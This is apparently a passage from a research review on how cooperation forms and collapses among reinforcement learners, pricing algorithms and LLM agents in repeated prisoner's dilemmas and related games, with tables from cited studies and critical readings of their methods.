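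This breakdown lasts three matches and ends only because both agents switch back to cooperating at the same time. If only one switches back, it earns 0 again, its estimate for cooperating falls further, and the breakdown lasts longer.

A change in the scale of the payoffs can have the same effect. Halving all the payoffs leaves the game strategically identical, but the agents observe the change only in the action they are taking. Their estimate for cooperating falls towards 3.75 while their estimate for defecting stays at 6.5, and after eight rounds both agents switch to defection, at least for a while. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, report a related problem in agents that learn to pay one another for cooperating. One established method achieved high cooperation with the original payoffs but lost it when the payoffs were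 rescaled, because the payments it had learned were tied to the original scale. A method that instead exchanges differences in reward sustained cooperation. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, rescaling every payoff leaves the robust strategies unchanged.

### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

Since an agent updates only the action it takes, it can go on cooperating out of ignorance. Geng and colleagues show that this can happen even in a single-round donation game, where defecting always pays more. Learners that start with optimistic estimates can settle in a state where the two estimates are equal and they cooperate more often than they defect. This state exists only if

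ε < 1 − √(c/b).

When the benefit is three times the cost, cooperation can be stable up to an exploration rate of 42%. Above that rate, the agents try defecting often enough to learn that it has a higher payoff, and mutual defection is the only stable outcome. At a more typical exploration rate of 5%, the cooperative state disappears only when the benefit is less than about 1.11 times the cost.

More exploration can end cooperation in two ways. It can set off punishment between agents who had good reason to cooperate, as in the worked example, or it can correct a mistake that kept other agents cooperating. An operator could tell these apart by computing the best reply to the partner's strategy before cooperation breaks down. In the second case, the best reply is already to defect.

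### From random learning to smooth equations

Individual learning histories are noisy, so theorists often study their average. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) does this for a simpler learner that has no table and shifts its probabilities towards actions that have earned a payoff. Let x be the probability of cooperating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After cooperating and receiving a payoff u, the agent raises x by θu(1 − x), where θ is a small step size. After defecting and receiving u, it lowers x by θux.

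The agent cooperates with probability x and defects with probability 1 − x. If the average payoffs from the two actions are u_C and u_D, the expected change in x is

x × θu_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) × θu_D x = θx(1 − x)(u_C − u_D).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a strategy's share of a large population changes. With small steps, the random part averages out over many rounds, so the learner follows the equation closely for any fixed length of time, though not necessarily forever. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019) extended the approach to Q-learning and similar methods in games with several states, assuming that agents collect a very large sample of play before each update.

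With this equation, results from population models can carry over to a single pair of agents. Suppose two learners each choose between grim trigger and always-defect at the start of every match, and choose grim trigger with probabilities x and y. At δ = 0.6, each learner's probability rises whenever the other's is above one half. The pair ends in cooperation if x + y starts above 1 and in defection if it starts below 1. For example, if one learner starts at 80%, both end up cooperating if the other starts at 30%, but defecting if it starts at 10%.

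As in the population model, a fall in δ moves the boundary between the two basins. At δ = 0.55, two learners who are both still at 60% move towards defection instead of cooperation. A pair that has settled near 100% keeps cooperating until δ falls below 0.5, where cooperation stops being an equilibrium. According to the smooth equations, a small fall in δ therefore threatens cooperation much more when agents are still learning than when they have finished.

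### When learning stabilises cooperation

Geng and colleagues give a general test of whether a set of strategies is stable among Q-learners that explore at a constant rate. The set is stable if, in every state, each agent's prescribed action has a strictly higher expected discounted payoff than the alternatives, because small errors in the estimates then correct themselves. In the repeated donation game between agents that remember one round, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are the two cooperative strategies that pass. Tit-for-tat fails because a learner that faces it does better by always cooperating if the discount factor δ is above the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, and by always defecting otherwise. In their simulations, agents that started at mutual defection reliably learned win-stay lose-shift.

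The same test gives a tipping point for groups. In one of their public goods games, the k members of a group multiply their contributions by r_A while the shared environment is productive and by a smaller r_B once it has degraded. Each defector makes degradation more likely, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperating in both conditions is stable only if

k < r_A + δ(r_A − r_B),

provided that δ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 4 and r_B = 2, groups of five can sustain cooperation when δ is above 0.5, but groups of six can't at any δ below 1. Adding one member is enough to make cooperation unstable.

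These conditions say where learning can stay, not where it will go, since mutual defection also passes the test in the repeated donation game.

### Paying attention to the other agent

*Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Park, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2021) models agents that respond to each other's preferences as well as to payoffs. Each agent has an opinion z, which is positive when the agent favours cooperating. Payoffs push the opinion in one direction, and the partner's opinion pulls it towards agreement with strength u, which Park and colleagues call attention. Without this pull, the model reduces to an ordinary form of reinforcement learning.

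If the payoffs favoured neither action, raising the level of attention, u, would produce a pitchfork bifurcation. The agents would have no preference until u passed a critical value, where that neutral state would become unstable and two stable states would branch off, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma favour defection, so mutual defection is stable at every value of u, and mutual cooperation appears as a separate stable state only when u is large enough.

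With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the simplest choices for the model's other settings, the opinions stop changing when

z = (u − ¼) tanh z − ¾.

A cooperative solution exists only when attention, u, is above about 2.55. At that threshold, each agent cooperates with a probability of 88%, but if attention falls slightly below it, the probability drops to about 0.2%. Restoring the earlier level of attention doesn't restore cooperation, because mutual defection is still stable there. Cooperation in the tilted pitchfork ends through a fold, as in the network model, so the agents' opinions should recover more slowly from small disturbances as attention falls towards the threshold. However, the model assumes that agents are drawn towards their partner's choice for its own sake, and a learner that responds only to its own payoffs has no term for this attraction.

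### Noise can help as well as harm

Real learners update on limited samples, so chance shifts their estimates. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies this effect in two learners that remember one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The fluctuations doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%. A pair that could get stuck in mutual defection without these fluctuations can escape through a lucky run of joint exploration.

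The same noise can also make a pair stop cooperating, as in the stag hunt that Geng and colleagues studied. When exploration is rare and R + S is larger than T + P, which makes cooperation the less risky choice, a defecting pair is more likely to start cooperating at any given time than a cooperating pair is to stop. If it is ten times as likely, the pair cooperates about 91% of the time. Doubling the sample used for each update would raise the ratio to roughly a hundred and the share of time to 99%, but both kinds of switch would become much rarer, and a pair that started in defection might take a very long time to begin cooperating.

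A change in payoffs can therefore undermine cooperation without removing the equilibrium. Once R + S drops below T + P, noise begins to favour defection. The pair may keep cooperating for a long time, then break down at a moment nobody could predict from the payoffs.

### What pairs of algorithms learn

The most detailed evidence on how Q-learners behave after training comes from Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*. They used payoffs of T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, three values of the reward R and four values of δ, and compared the algorithms with people who had played the same games. They trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each combination of R and δ. Training ended when neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. They then switched off learning and exploration and measured cooperation over 1,000 further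 rounds.

Each cell of the table gives three cooperation rates in per cent, for algorithms with standard exploration, algorithms with heavy exploration, and people. In these runs, all the algorithms remember one round. During training, an agent tries each entry in its own table at random about 20 times with standard exploration and about 1,000 times with heavy exploration. The last row gives the value of δ above which the strategic-risk criterion predicts cooperation.

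| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 21 | 3 / 0 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 0 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 60 | 31 / 27 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 0 / 36 | 39 / 20 / 80 | 66 / 81 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 8 / 52 | 55 / 85 / 83 | 60 / 91 / 88 |
| Criterion | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

As the criterion predicts, the algorithms' cooperation rate is zero in all three cells where δ is below it. Above it, the rate ranges from almost zero to 91%. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the criterion predicts cooperation and 60% of human choices are cooperative, but the algorithms almost never cooperate.

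Whether win-stay lose-shift can be an equilibrium helps explain the results under heavy exploration. The strategy is an equilibrium only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.67 for R = 40 and 0.09 for R = 48. At R = 32 the expression is above 1, so no δ is high enough, and the heavily exploring algorithms reach a cooperation rate of only 8% even at δ = 0.95. These algorithms can fail to cooperate even when win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium, as they do at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Kasberger and colleagues found an even sharper transition among heavily exploring algorithms that remembered two rounds. At R = 48, the cooperation rate of these algorithms rose from about 3% at δ = 0.75 to nearly 100% at δ = 0.9.

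Individual pairs differ widely from these averages. At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, pairs with standard exploration cooperate 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. If every pair either always cooperated or never did, the standard deviation would be 50 points, so most pairs must be near one extreme. Identical algorithms playing the same game reach different long-run states because their starting estimates and exploration are random.

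At R = 48 many pairs learn an intermediate strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift. An agent with this strategy cooperates only after both have defected, so two of them alternate indefinitely between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It is the most common strategy at δ = 0.9 and above. It arises in a similar way to the recovery in the worked example. While both agents defect, their estimates for defecting fall, and if both switch at about the same time, the reward for mutual cooperation reinforces the switch. An observer who saw only the first two rounds of such a cycle might mistake it for a breakdown of cooperation.

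Agents that keep changing partners cooperate much less. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched algorithms after each match within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger, which the algorithms had hardly ever learned with a fixed partner, became the main cooperative strategy. Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for the rest of the match.

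Son and colleagues found a similar effect in networks of 32 agents that used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, and each agent saw only its current opponent's last move. On randomly wired networks with more than a fifth of the possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Agents cooperated more on sparser networks, which had longer paths between agents. Letting agents choose their partners also helped, but it helped less when they could identify each opponent and saw only its last move, because defectors then sought out unconditional cooperators and avoided agents that retaliated.

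Neither study records a collapse in the sense used here. Kasberger and colleagues deliberately leave out what happens during training, and they use different pairs of agents for different values of δ. The transition they find between δ = 0.75 and δ = 0.9 suggests that cooperation in a trained pair might collapse if δ fell while the pair was still learning, but they did not lower δ for any cooperating pair.

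### Learning against people

The strategic-risk criterion did better in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024). With payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0, the criterion gives a threshold of δ = 0.583. The experiment had 1,847 online participants and used δ = 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85. Some participants played each other, some played an algorithm that imitated those people, and some played an algorithm trained against the imitator to maximise its own payoff. In the first round, the payoff-maximising algorithm never cooperated at the two lower values of δ and always cooperated at 0.85.

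That fits the criterion exactly, but any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm may have learned the best reply to the population it faced. Grim trigger is a better choice than always-defect only if the probability that the partner also plays grim trigger is above 92% at δ = 0.4, 56% at 0.55 and 14% at 0.85. When people played each other, they cooperated in the first round 41%, 53% and 77% of the time. If we treat these rates as the share of conditional cooperators, grim trigger was the better choice only at δ = 0.85.

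This may also explain why the criterion predicted so much less for the Q-learners that trained against each other. The imitator didn't learn, so the algorithm trained against it had a fixed environment with plenty of cooperation. Two Q-learners that both start to defect early in training give each other no evidence that cooperating brings higher rewards.

After training, the algorithm played against people who behaved differently from the imitator. At δ = 0.85, the algorithm always cooperated in the first round, but participants who knew that their opponent was a profit-maximising algorithm did so only 57% of the time. These participants earned an average of 87 points a round, while the algorithm earned 56. Its strategy had been profitable against the training population, but the participants could exploit it.

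### Pricing algorithms after a price cut or a replacement

Pricing is the main practical case. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and a seller who undercuts the other is defecting. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) and *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021) simulated Q-learners in such markets. According to Kasberger and colleagues' summary of the results, the algorithms often learned to keep prices high, and after one deviated, average prices dropped and then gradually rose again.

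The return to high prices shows that the arrangement survived the drop, even though the drop looks like a breakdown. The drop resembles the temporary price wars in Green and Porter's model, except that these algorithms can see each other's prices, so the punishment follows an actual price cut rather than a chance fall in demand. The return depends on both sellers keeping the strategies they learned together.

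Replacing one seller's algorithm removes that condition. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested pricing algorithms outside the setting in which they had trained and found that collusion consistently broke down, with prices returning to those of a single-round equilibrium. They attribute this to overfitting, since each algorithm had adapted to one rival. Restricting the strategies that algorithms could learn made collusion more robust.

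More recent tests of replacement or retraining are hard to find, but the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues identified show what can go wrong. At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat each account for about 18% of the strategies learned. Take one agent from a pair that plays win-stay lose-shift, match it with one that plays tit-for-tat, and switch learning off. If they start from mutual cooperation, they continue it indefinitely. After a single mistaken defection, however, they repeat the same three rounds for ever:

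| Round of the cycle | Win-stay lose-shift agent | Tit-for-tat agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 | Defects | Defects |

Each agent now cooperates only a third of the time, and mutual cooperation never returns without another mistake. Two win-stay lose-shift agents would have recovered in two rounds. The replacement has no visible effect, so an observer would probably blame the collapse on the mistake, even though the mismatch between the agents made it possible. An operator could find the problem beforehand by forcing one defection after each replacement and checking whether cooperation returns.

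If both algorithms keep learning, they can adapt to each other, but slowly. In Kasberger and colleagues' simulations, training stopped only when strategies had not changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. Two sellers that changed prices every hour would need more than eleven years to play 100,000 rounds. Companies can train their algorithms in simulation instead, but an algorithm trained against a simulated rival still has the same problem when it meets the real one.

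The learning rule also affects prices. Kasberger and colleagues cite simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) in which prices quickly fell to the single-round equilibrium when algorithms updated their estimates for every possible price after each round. Prices stayed higher when algorithms updated only the estimate for the price they had charged. A software update that switched algorithms from the second rule to the first could end high prices without any change in the market.

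### Agents whose weights stay fixed during play

An LLM agent normally doesn't update its weights, the numbers set in training, while it plays. It has no learning rate, exploration schedule or table in which one estimate can overtake another. If it stops cooperating in the middle of a match, the cause must be the text it was given, random sampling of its answers, or a change someone made to the program. Simulated learners therefore can't show how many defections such an agent will tolerate or how fast it will switch to defecting.

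Even the effect of the payoffs may not carry over to language models. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, an earlier version of the same study, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) also had ChatGPT play these games. The factors that drive cooperation among people and Q-learners, such as R and δ, had no significant effect. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5, so this is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that an agent can cooperate without responding to incentives as a payoff-maximising learner would.

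The results for trained algorithms with learning switched off apply more closely to LLM agents. Both are fixed rules that turn recent history into a move, although an LLM agent's rule takes in far more input and may be random. In both cases, two rules that each cooperate well with other partners may never recover from a slip when paired with each other. Experimenters can read a Q-learner's rule from eight numbers, but they have to infer an LLM agent's rule from how it plays.

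Learning dynamics could still matter between versions of a model. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning, and if they train several agents against one another, each agent's training again changes what the others should learn. An update could then replace a cooperative version with an uncooperative one, even if no agent had defected during play, and users would see the change that day.

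## Experiments with language-model agents in repeated games

In a typical experiment with LLM agents, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and a record of past rounds, and the model returns an action. The program does the same for the other agent, calculates the payoffs, adds the round to the record and starts the next one. The model's weights stay fixed, and its only information about earlier rounds is what the program puts in the prompt. Apart from chance, an agent therefore changes its strategy only because the prompt has changed.

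Experimenters can shorten, delete or rewrite an agent's record of earlier rounds and see what it does next, but they can't erase a person's memory of being cheated. Two recent studies altered agents' records, and their results seem at first to disagree.

### More history, less cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds the agents could see. They used seven open models, and each model played against copies of itself in four games:

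- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0
- a public goods game with three players, who have one point each, and a pool that grows by half
- a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- a trust game, in which mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection 4 each.

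The agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Liu and colleagues ran each combination of model, game and history length three times. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in five of the 28 model–game settings.

| Model and game | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 21 |
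| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 93 | 99 | 58 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26 | 89 | 50 | 35 | 62 | 10 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 38 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 settings as "cursed", meaning that cooperation fell as the window grew. The other ten stayed at or near full cooperation with any window of two rounds or more. The best-known result, GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 92.1% to 20.6% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, is unusual for that game, in which five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they could see one past round. As the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation in the cursed settings fell by 3 to 85 percentage points, with a median of about 39. Only GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game fell from above 90% to below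 10%, the levels at which Nowak's simulated populations entered the cooperative and defective states.

Incentives can't explain the decline. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, far above the thresholds for cooperation in equilibrium theory. At these payoffs, a player in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate even if the chance that its partner is playing grim trigger is only about 1%. Tit-for-tat needs a record of just one round, so a longer record gives the agents no new reason to defect.

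Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional stray defection triggers retaliation, which stays in the prompt until it drops out of the window. To see how strong this effect could be, suppose two agents always cooperate when their window contains no defection and otherwise each cooperate with probability one half. After a slip, they return to full cooperation only once mutual cooperation fills the window. This takes 20 rounds on average with a window of two, 84 with a window of three, and 1,364 with a window of five. GPT-OSS-20B shows a similar decline, cooperating 85% of the time with a window of three rounds and 36% with a window of five. Other models clearly follow this pattern less closely. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, still cooperated 99% of the time in the trust game with a window of five.

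The published cooperation rates cover 500 rounds, so the matches seem to have continued regardless of the stated 1% chance that each round would be the last. If they had ended at random with that probability, they would have lasted 100 rounds on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would have reached round 500. More than half would have ended before an 80-round window had filled up, so the longest windows would probably have done less harm.

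### Did cooperation collapse within a run?

The table compares separate runs with different windows. A low average could mean that a pair cooperated for a long time and then stopped, or that it hardly cooperated at all. Liu and colleagues don't publish round-by-round cooperation rates, but they report two average payoffs, one that weights all rounds equally and one that discounts each round by a factor of 0.99. The first 100 rounds make up 20% of the plain average and 64% of the discounted one, so comparing the two can show whether cooperation changed over time.

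For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma with an 80-round window, the average payoff is 114, or 134 with discounting, which gives early rounds more weight. Mutual defection pays 100 and mutual cooperation 200, so cooperation was much more common early in the runs. The averages and their spread roughly fit three runs in which mutual cooperation stopped abruptly after about 20, 20 and 170 rounds. They fit a gradual decline over similar periods about equally well, so they don't establish whether the decline was sudden.

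In the traveler's dilemma with a 40-round window, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 points. This fits one run of nearly full cooperation and two of almost none. The average payoffs imply that the two failed runs had at most about five rounds of full cooperation, so cooperation never really formed in them, rather than forming and then collapsing. Identical agents thus ended up in opposite states in different runs of the same game, as many pairs of Q-learners did. Gemma-3-12B, playing the same game with an 80-round window, averaged a payoff of 3.34 without discounting and 2.80 with it, so its payoffs improved as the runs went on.

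The strict definition of cooperation in the traveler's dilemma also exaggerates one of the largest drops. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate falls from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff falls only from 4.85 to 3.97. The agents apparently moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4, which is still far above the single-round equilibrium of 2.

### Testing what causes the decline

To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, Liu and colleagues kept the trust-game window at 80 rounds but replaced most of the record with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The next table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

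| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

All five models cooperated more with a long record containing 78 false friendly rounds than with a short record, so length alone does not reduce cooperation. The improvement shrank as more real rounds became visible, and with 40 real rounds Llama-4-Scout-17B's cooperation rate fell back to 12%. This is the most convincing of the tests, though any agent that judges its partner by past behaviour would react the same way to the false record. The test also doesn't show which part of a real record reduces cooperation, such as the first defection or the long retaliation that follows.

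Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' written reasoning. In the settings where cooperation survived an 80-round window, about 50% of the matched keywords were forward-looking, such as "future" or "reputation", compared with 34% in the others. But agents stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about, so the decline could have caused the difference. The list of backward-looking words also includes "consistently" and "pattern", which an agent might use to describe a partner who always cooperates.

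To test whether forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round window, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The gains outside the public goods game show that the model learned more than a particular action label. But it may have learned only to cooperate, because 98% of the examples that passed the filter for forward-looking reasoning ended in a cooperative choice. Cooperation also rose at short windows, where there was little decline to repair. The paper does not report a control model trained on cooperative choices with a different style of reasoning, or a match against a defector, which an unconditional cooperator would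 keep losing. Either would help to separate the two explanations.

In another test, they told the agents to give only an action, without any reasoning. At the 80-round window, this increased cooperation in 17 of the 28 settings, reduced it in four and made no difference in seven. The largest change was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time with written reasoning and 100% without it. Reasoning isn't necessary for the decline, though. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 97% to 25% in the prisoner's dilemma between windows of 2 and 80 rounds, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 2% in the trust game. (The GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before they answer, so the instruction may not have stopped them from doing so.)

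The results without reasoning look wrong for a window of 3 rounds. Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time in the public goods game with that window, but never with a window of 2 or 5. Several other models' results also jump at a window of 3, to values close to their results with reasoning. Liu and colleagues may have used the reasoning prompt for these runs by mistake.

In a final experiment, agents with different windows played together. In the trust game, the agent that saw 80 rounds cooperated 10 to 28 points less than its partner, which saw two. The two roles have different payoffs, and the agent with the short window was player 1 in the reported matches, so the roles may account for part of the gap. In the public goods game, adding agents with long windows reduced cooperation in groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents. In groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B agents, cooperation was higher with one or two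 long-window agents (89% and 90%) than with none (83%), and it dropped to 46% only when all three had long windows.

### Deleting the record in the middle of a match

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested whether deleting a record of past defections helps agents start cooperating again. They used GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and two Gemini Flash models. Each agent played 20 rounds, numbered 0 to 19, against a script that always defects, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. From round 14, they deleted the opponent's defections from the record, showed only the last three or seven rounds, or changed nothing. For comparison, half of the agents never saw any history. Half also wrote reflections on their play, which stayed in their later prompts.

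The experiment consisted of 48 runs, with only three for each combination of model, history and reflection. Each run included four versions of a 20-round match, which makes 3,840 rounds in total, so each of the 3,840 "match records" is a single decision.

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defection deepens the collapse of cooperation, but their figures don't support this. The table shows the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, from rounds 0–13 to rounds 14–19.

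| | No change to record | Defections deleted | Last 3 rounds shown | Last 7 rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with history | −10.02 | −4.17 | −7.04 | −9.23 |
| Agents without history | −0.69 | −5.95 | −1.69 | −4.86 |

Among agents with history, cooperation fell less when the defections were deleted from the record than when the record was left intact. Even this difference may be due to chance, because results for the agents in the second row differ by up to five points although they had no record to edit.

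Most of the decline also comes from the opening round rather than from a change at round 14. All the agents with history cooperated in the opening round, which raises their average for rounds 0–13. If cooperation had stayed constant from round 1 onward, this comparison would still show a drop of about 6.4 points, which is most of the 7.6-point average drop in the first row.

The real fall came at the start. After a single defection, cooperation among agents with history fell from 100% to 4% in the matches where the record was later left unedited, and to zero in those where the defections were later deleted. The two groups were under the same conditions at that point because no edits had been made. This is the steepest fall within a match in any of these experiments, but it doesn't qualify as a collapse of cooperation because the cooperative phase lasted only one round. Defecting was also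 the right response to an opponent that never cooperates.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Liu and colleagues replaced a bad record with a good one, while Monoli and colleagues removed a bad record and put nothing in its place. An agent without a record has little reason to trust its partner, and most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games when their window was zero. The reflections also matter, because an agent that had written that its opponent couldn't be trusted still read this after the defections had disappeared from the record. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points after round 14 with reflections, compared with 2.7 points without them. The opponent also kept defecting, so an agent that gave it another chance would have scored lower.

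To compare the two methods properly, an experimenter would need to use both on the same agents, playing each other, and delete the agents' notes along with the record.

### How models react to a single defection

According to Liu and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) also showed that models can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but often become unforgiving once the other player defects. The games lasted at most ten rounds. Cooperation between two agents that never forgive would be as fragile as cooperation between two grim-trigger players.

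*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's reaction to being exploited depends strongly on the type of model. Five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters played 30-round matches against scripted opponents, some generous and some exploitative. The three models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated, on average, 49 percentage points less after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. On the same measure, of the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 14 points less, while Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 28 points more.

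An accidental defection should therefore be much more likely to end cooperation between two of the reasoning models than between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama's tolerance of defection makes it easy to exploit, like the unconditional cooperators that let defectors invade in the evolutionary models.

### Slower communication

Retaliation can deter defection only if it comes soon enough. In most experiments each agent sees the other's last move before choosing again, but agents that communicate over a network may see it late. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) studied such delays in a prisoner's dilemma that ran continuously for 60 seconds. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each played against copies of themselves and could change their move every second. Changes took effect after a delay of up to 20 seconds, depending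 on the trial. The prompt told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward.

Mutual cooperation was most common without a delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds. The rate of mutual defection hardly changed. When mutual cooperation fell, the agents spent more time in states where one was exploiting the other.

The payoffs explain the left side of the U. A player who defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points a second instead of 3 until the other side's response takes effect, and so gains 2 extra points for each second of delay. One agent interpreted the lack of retaliation as patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues argue that on the right side, the delay is so long that rounds of exploitation and counter-exploitation become less frequent.

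A simple program that plays tit-for-tat 80% or 90% of the time reproduced the U-shape. The rest of the time, it defects with a probability equal to the delay in seconds multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2, which reaches 100% at 10 or 5 seconds respectively. Beyond that point, a longer delay can't increase this probability and only slows retaliation.

The recovery may depend on how short the trials were. A 60-second trial has time for at most three 20-second delays, and Nishimoto and colleagues measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds. Longer trials would show whether the agents were really cooperating more or had just not had time to retaliate. The researchers also ran only ten trials for each delay and gave all the agents the same preset personality, which was highly agreeable, careless and anxious.

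The delay was constant within each trial, so these results show which delays make cooperation less common, but not what happens when the delay increases between agents that are already cooperating.

### Defection near the end

When a prompt states the number of rounds, backward induction rules out cooperation from the start, but people typically cooperate until near the end. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also moved towards defection near the end of ten-round games played in English and Vietnamese.

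It is unclear whether Huynh and colleagues coded the choices in their prisoner's dilemma correctly. Two players who both choose Option A receive 6 each, and two who both choose Option B receive 2 each, so A is the cooperative choice if these numbers are rewards. They describe the numbers as payoffs but count A as defection, which would be correct if the prompts presented the numbers as penalties. If the prompts presented them as rewards, a drift towards "defection" would be a drift towards cooperation. The study also includes a three-player public goods game, in which the agents knew the number of rounds and the choices had clear labels.

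Jung and colleagues tested more directly for the human pattern, in which the first defection tends to come late in a match and move earlier with experience. They formed groups of five copies of a model, and every pair in a group played a ten-round match. The groups then repeated these matches, and the agents saw anonymous totals of earlier cooperation and defection. The models often didn't show the human pattern. Some defected early at random, and others switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. A drop in the average cooperation rate towards the last round could therefore hide matches in which cooperation had broken down much earlier.

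The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, suggests why it defected. It sometimes calculated that if the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1. This is correct for a single round but ignores later rounds, so defection always looks better, at any point in the match. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the reasoning model they tested first defected later and cooperated more stably, while an instruction-tuned model changed little. A player reasoning backwards from the last round would already have been considering the whole match, so the reminder should have made no difference.

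In some groups, they also instructed two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", the same 40% share that Mao and colleagues found among people. This made the other agents cooperate more if they were reasoning models, but less if they were instruction-tuned.

### Limits of these experiments

Liu et al. and Jung et al. used only open models, many of them small, and the other three studies mostly used cheaper or older commercial ones. Larger or newer models may behave differently, and size alone doesn't predict how. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at every window of at least one round, but in the trust game its cooperation fell further than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's did.

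Three runs are too few when a pair of agents tends to either cooperate or defect throughout. If both outcomes are equally likely, all three runs will agree a quarter of the time, and the result will look far more certain than it is. The thousands of rounds within these runs don't solve the problem, because each round depends on the ones before it.

The games also appear in the textbooks and research papers used to train language models. In one published example, Llama-4-Scout-17B's explanation of its choice refers to tit-for-tat by name. Such a model may be repeating well-known advice, and it might not recognise the same incentives in a negotiation over shared computing time. Wording can matter too. Jung and colleagues changed one model's behaviour with a single sentence, and Huynh and colleagues found that switching between English and Vietnamese sometimes had as large an effect as switching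 models.

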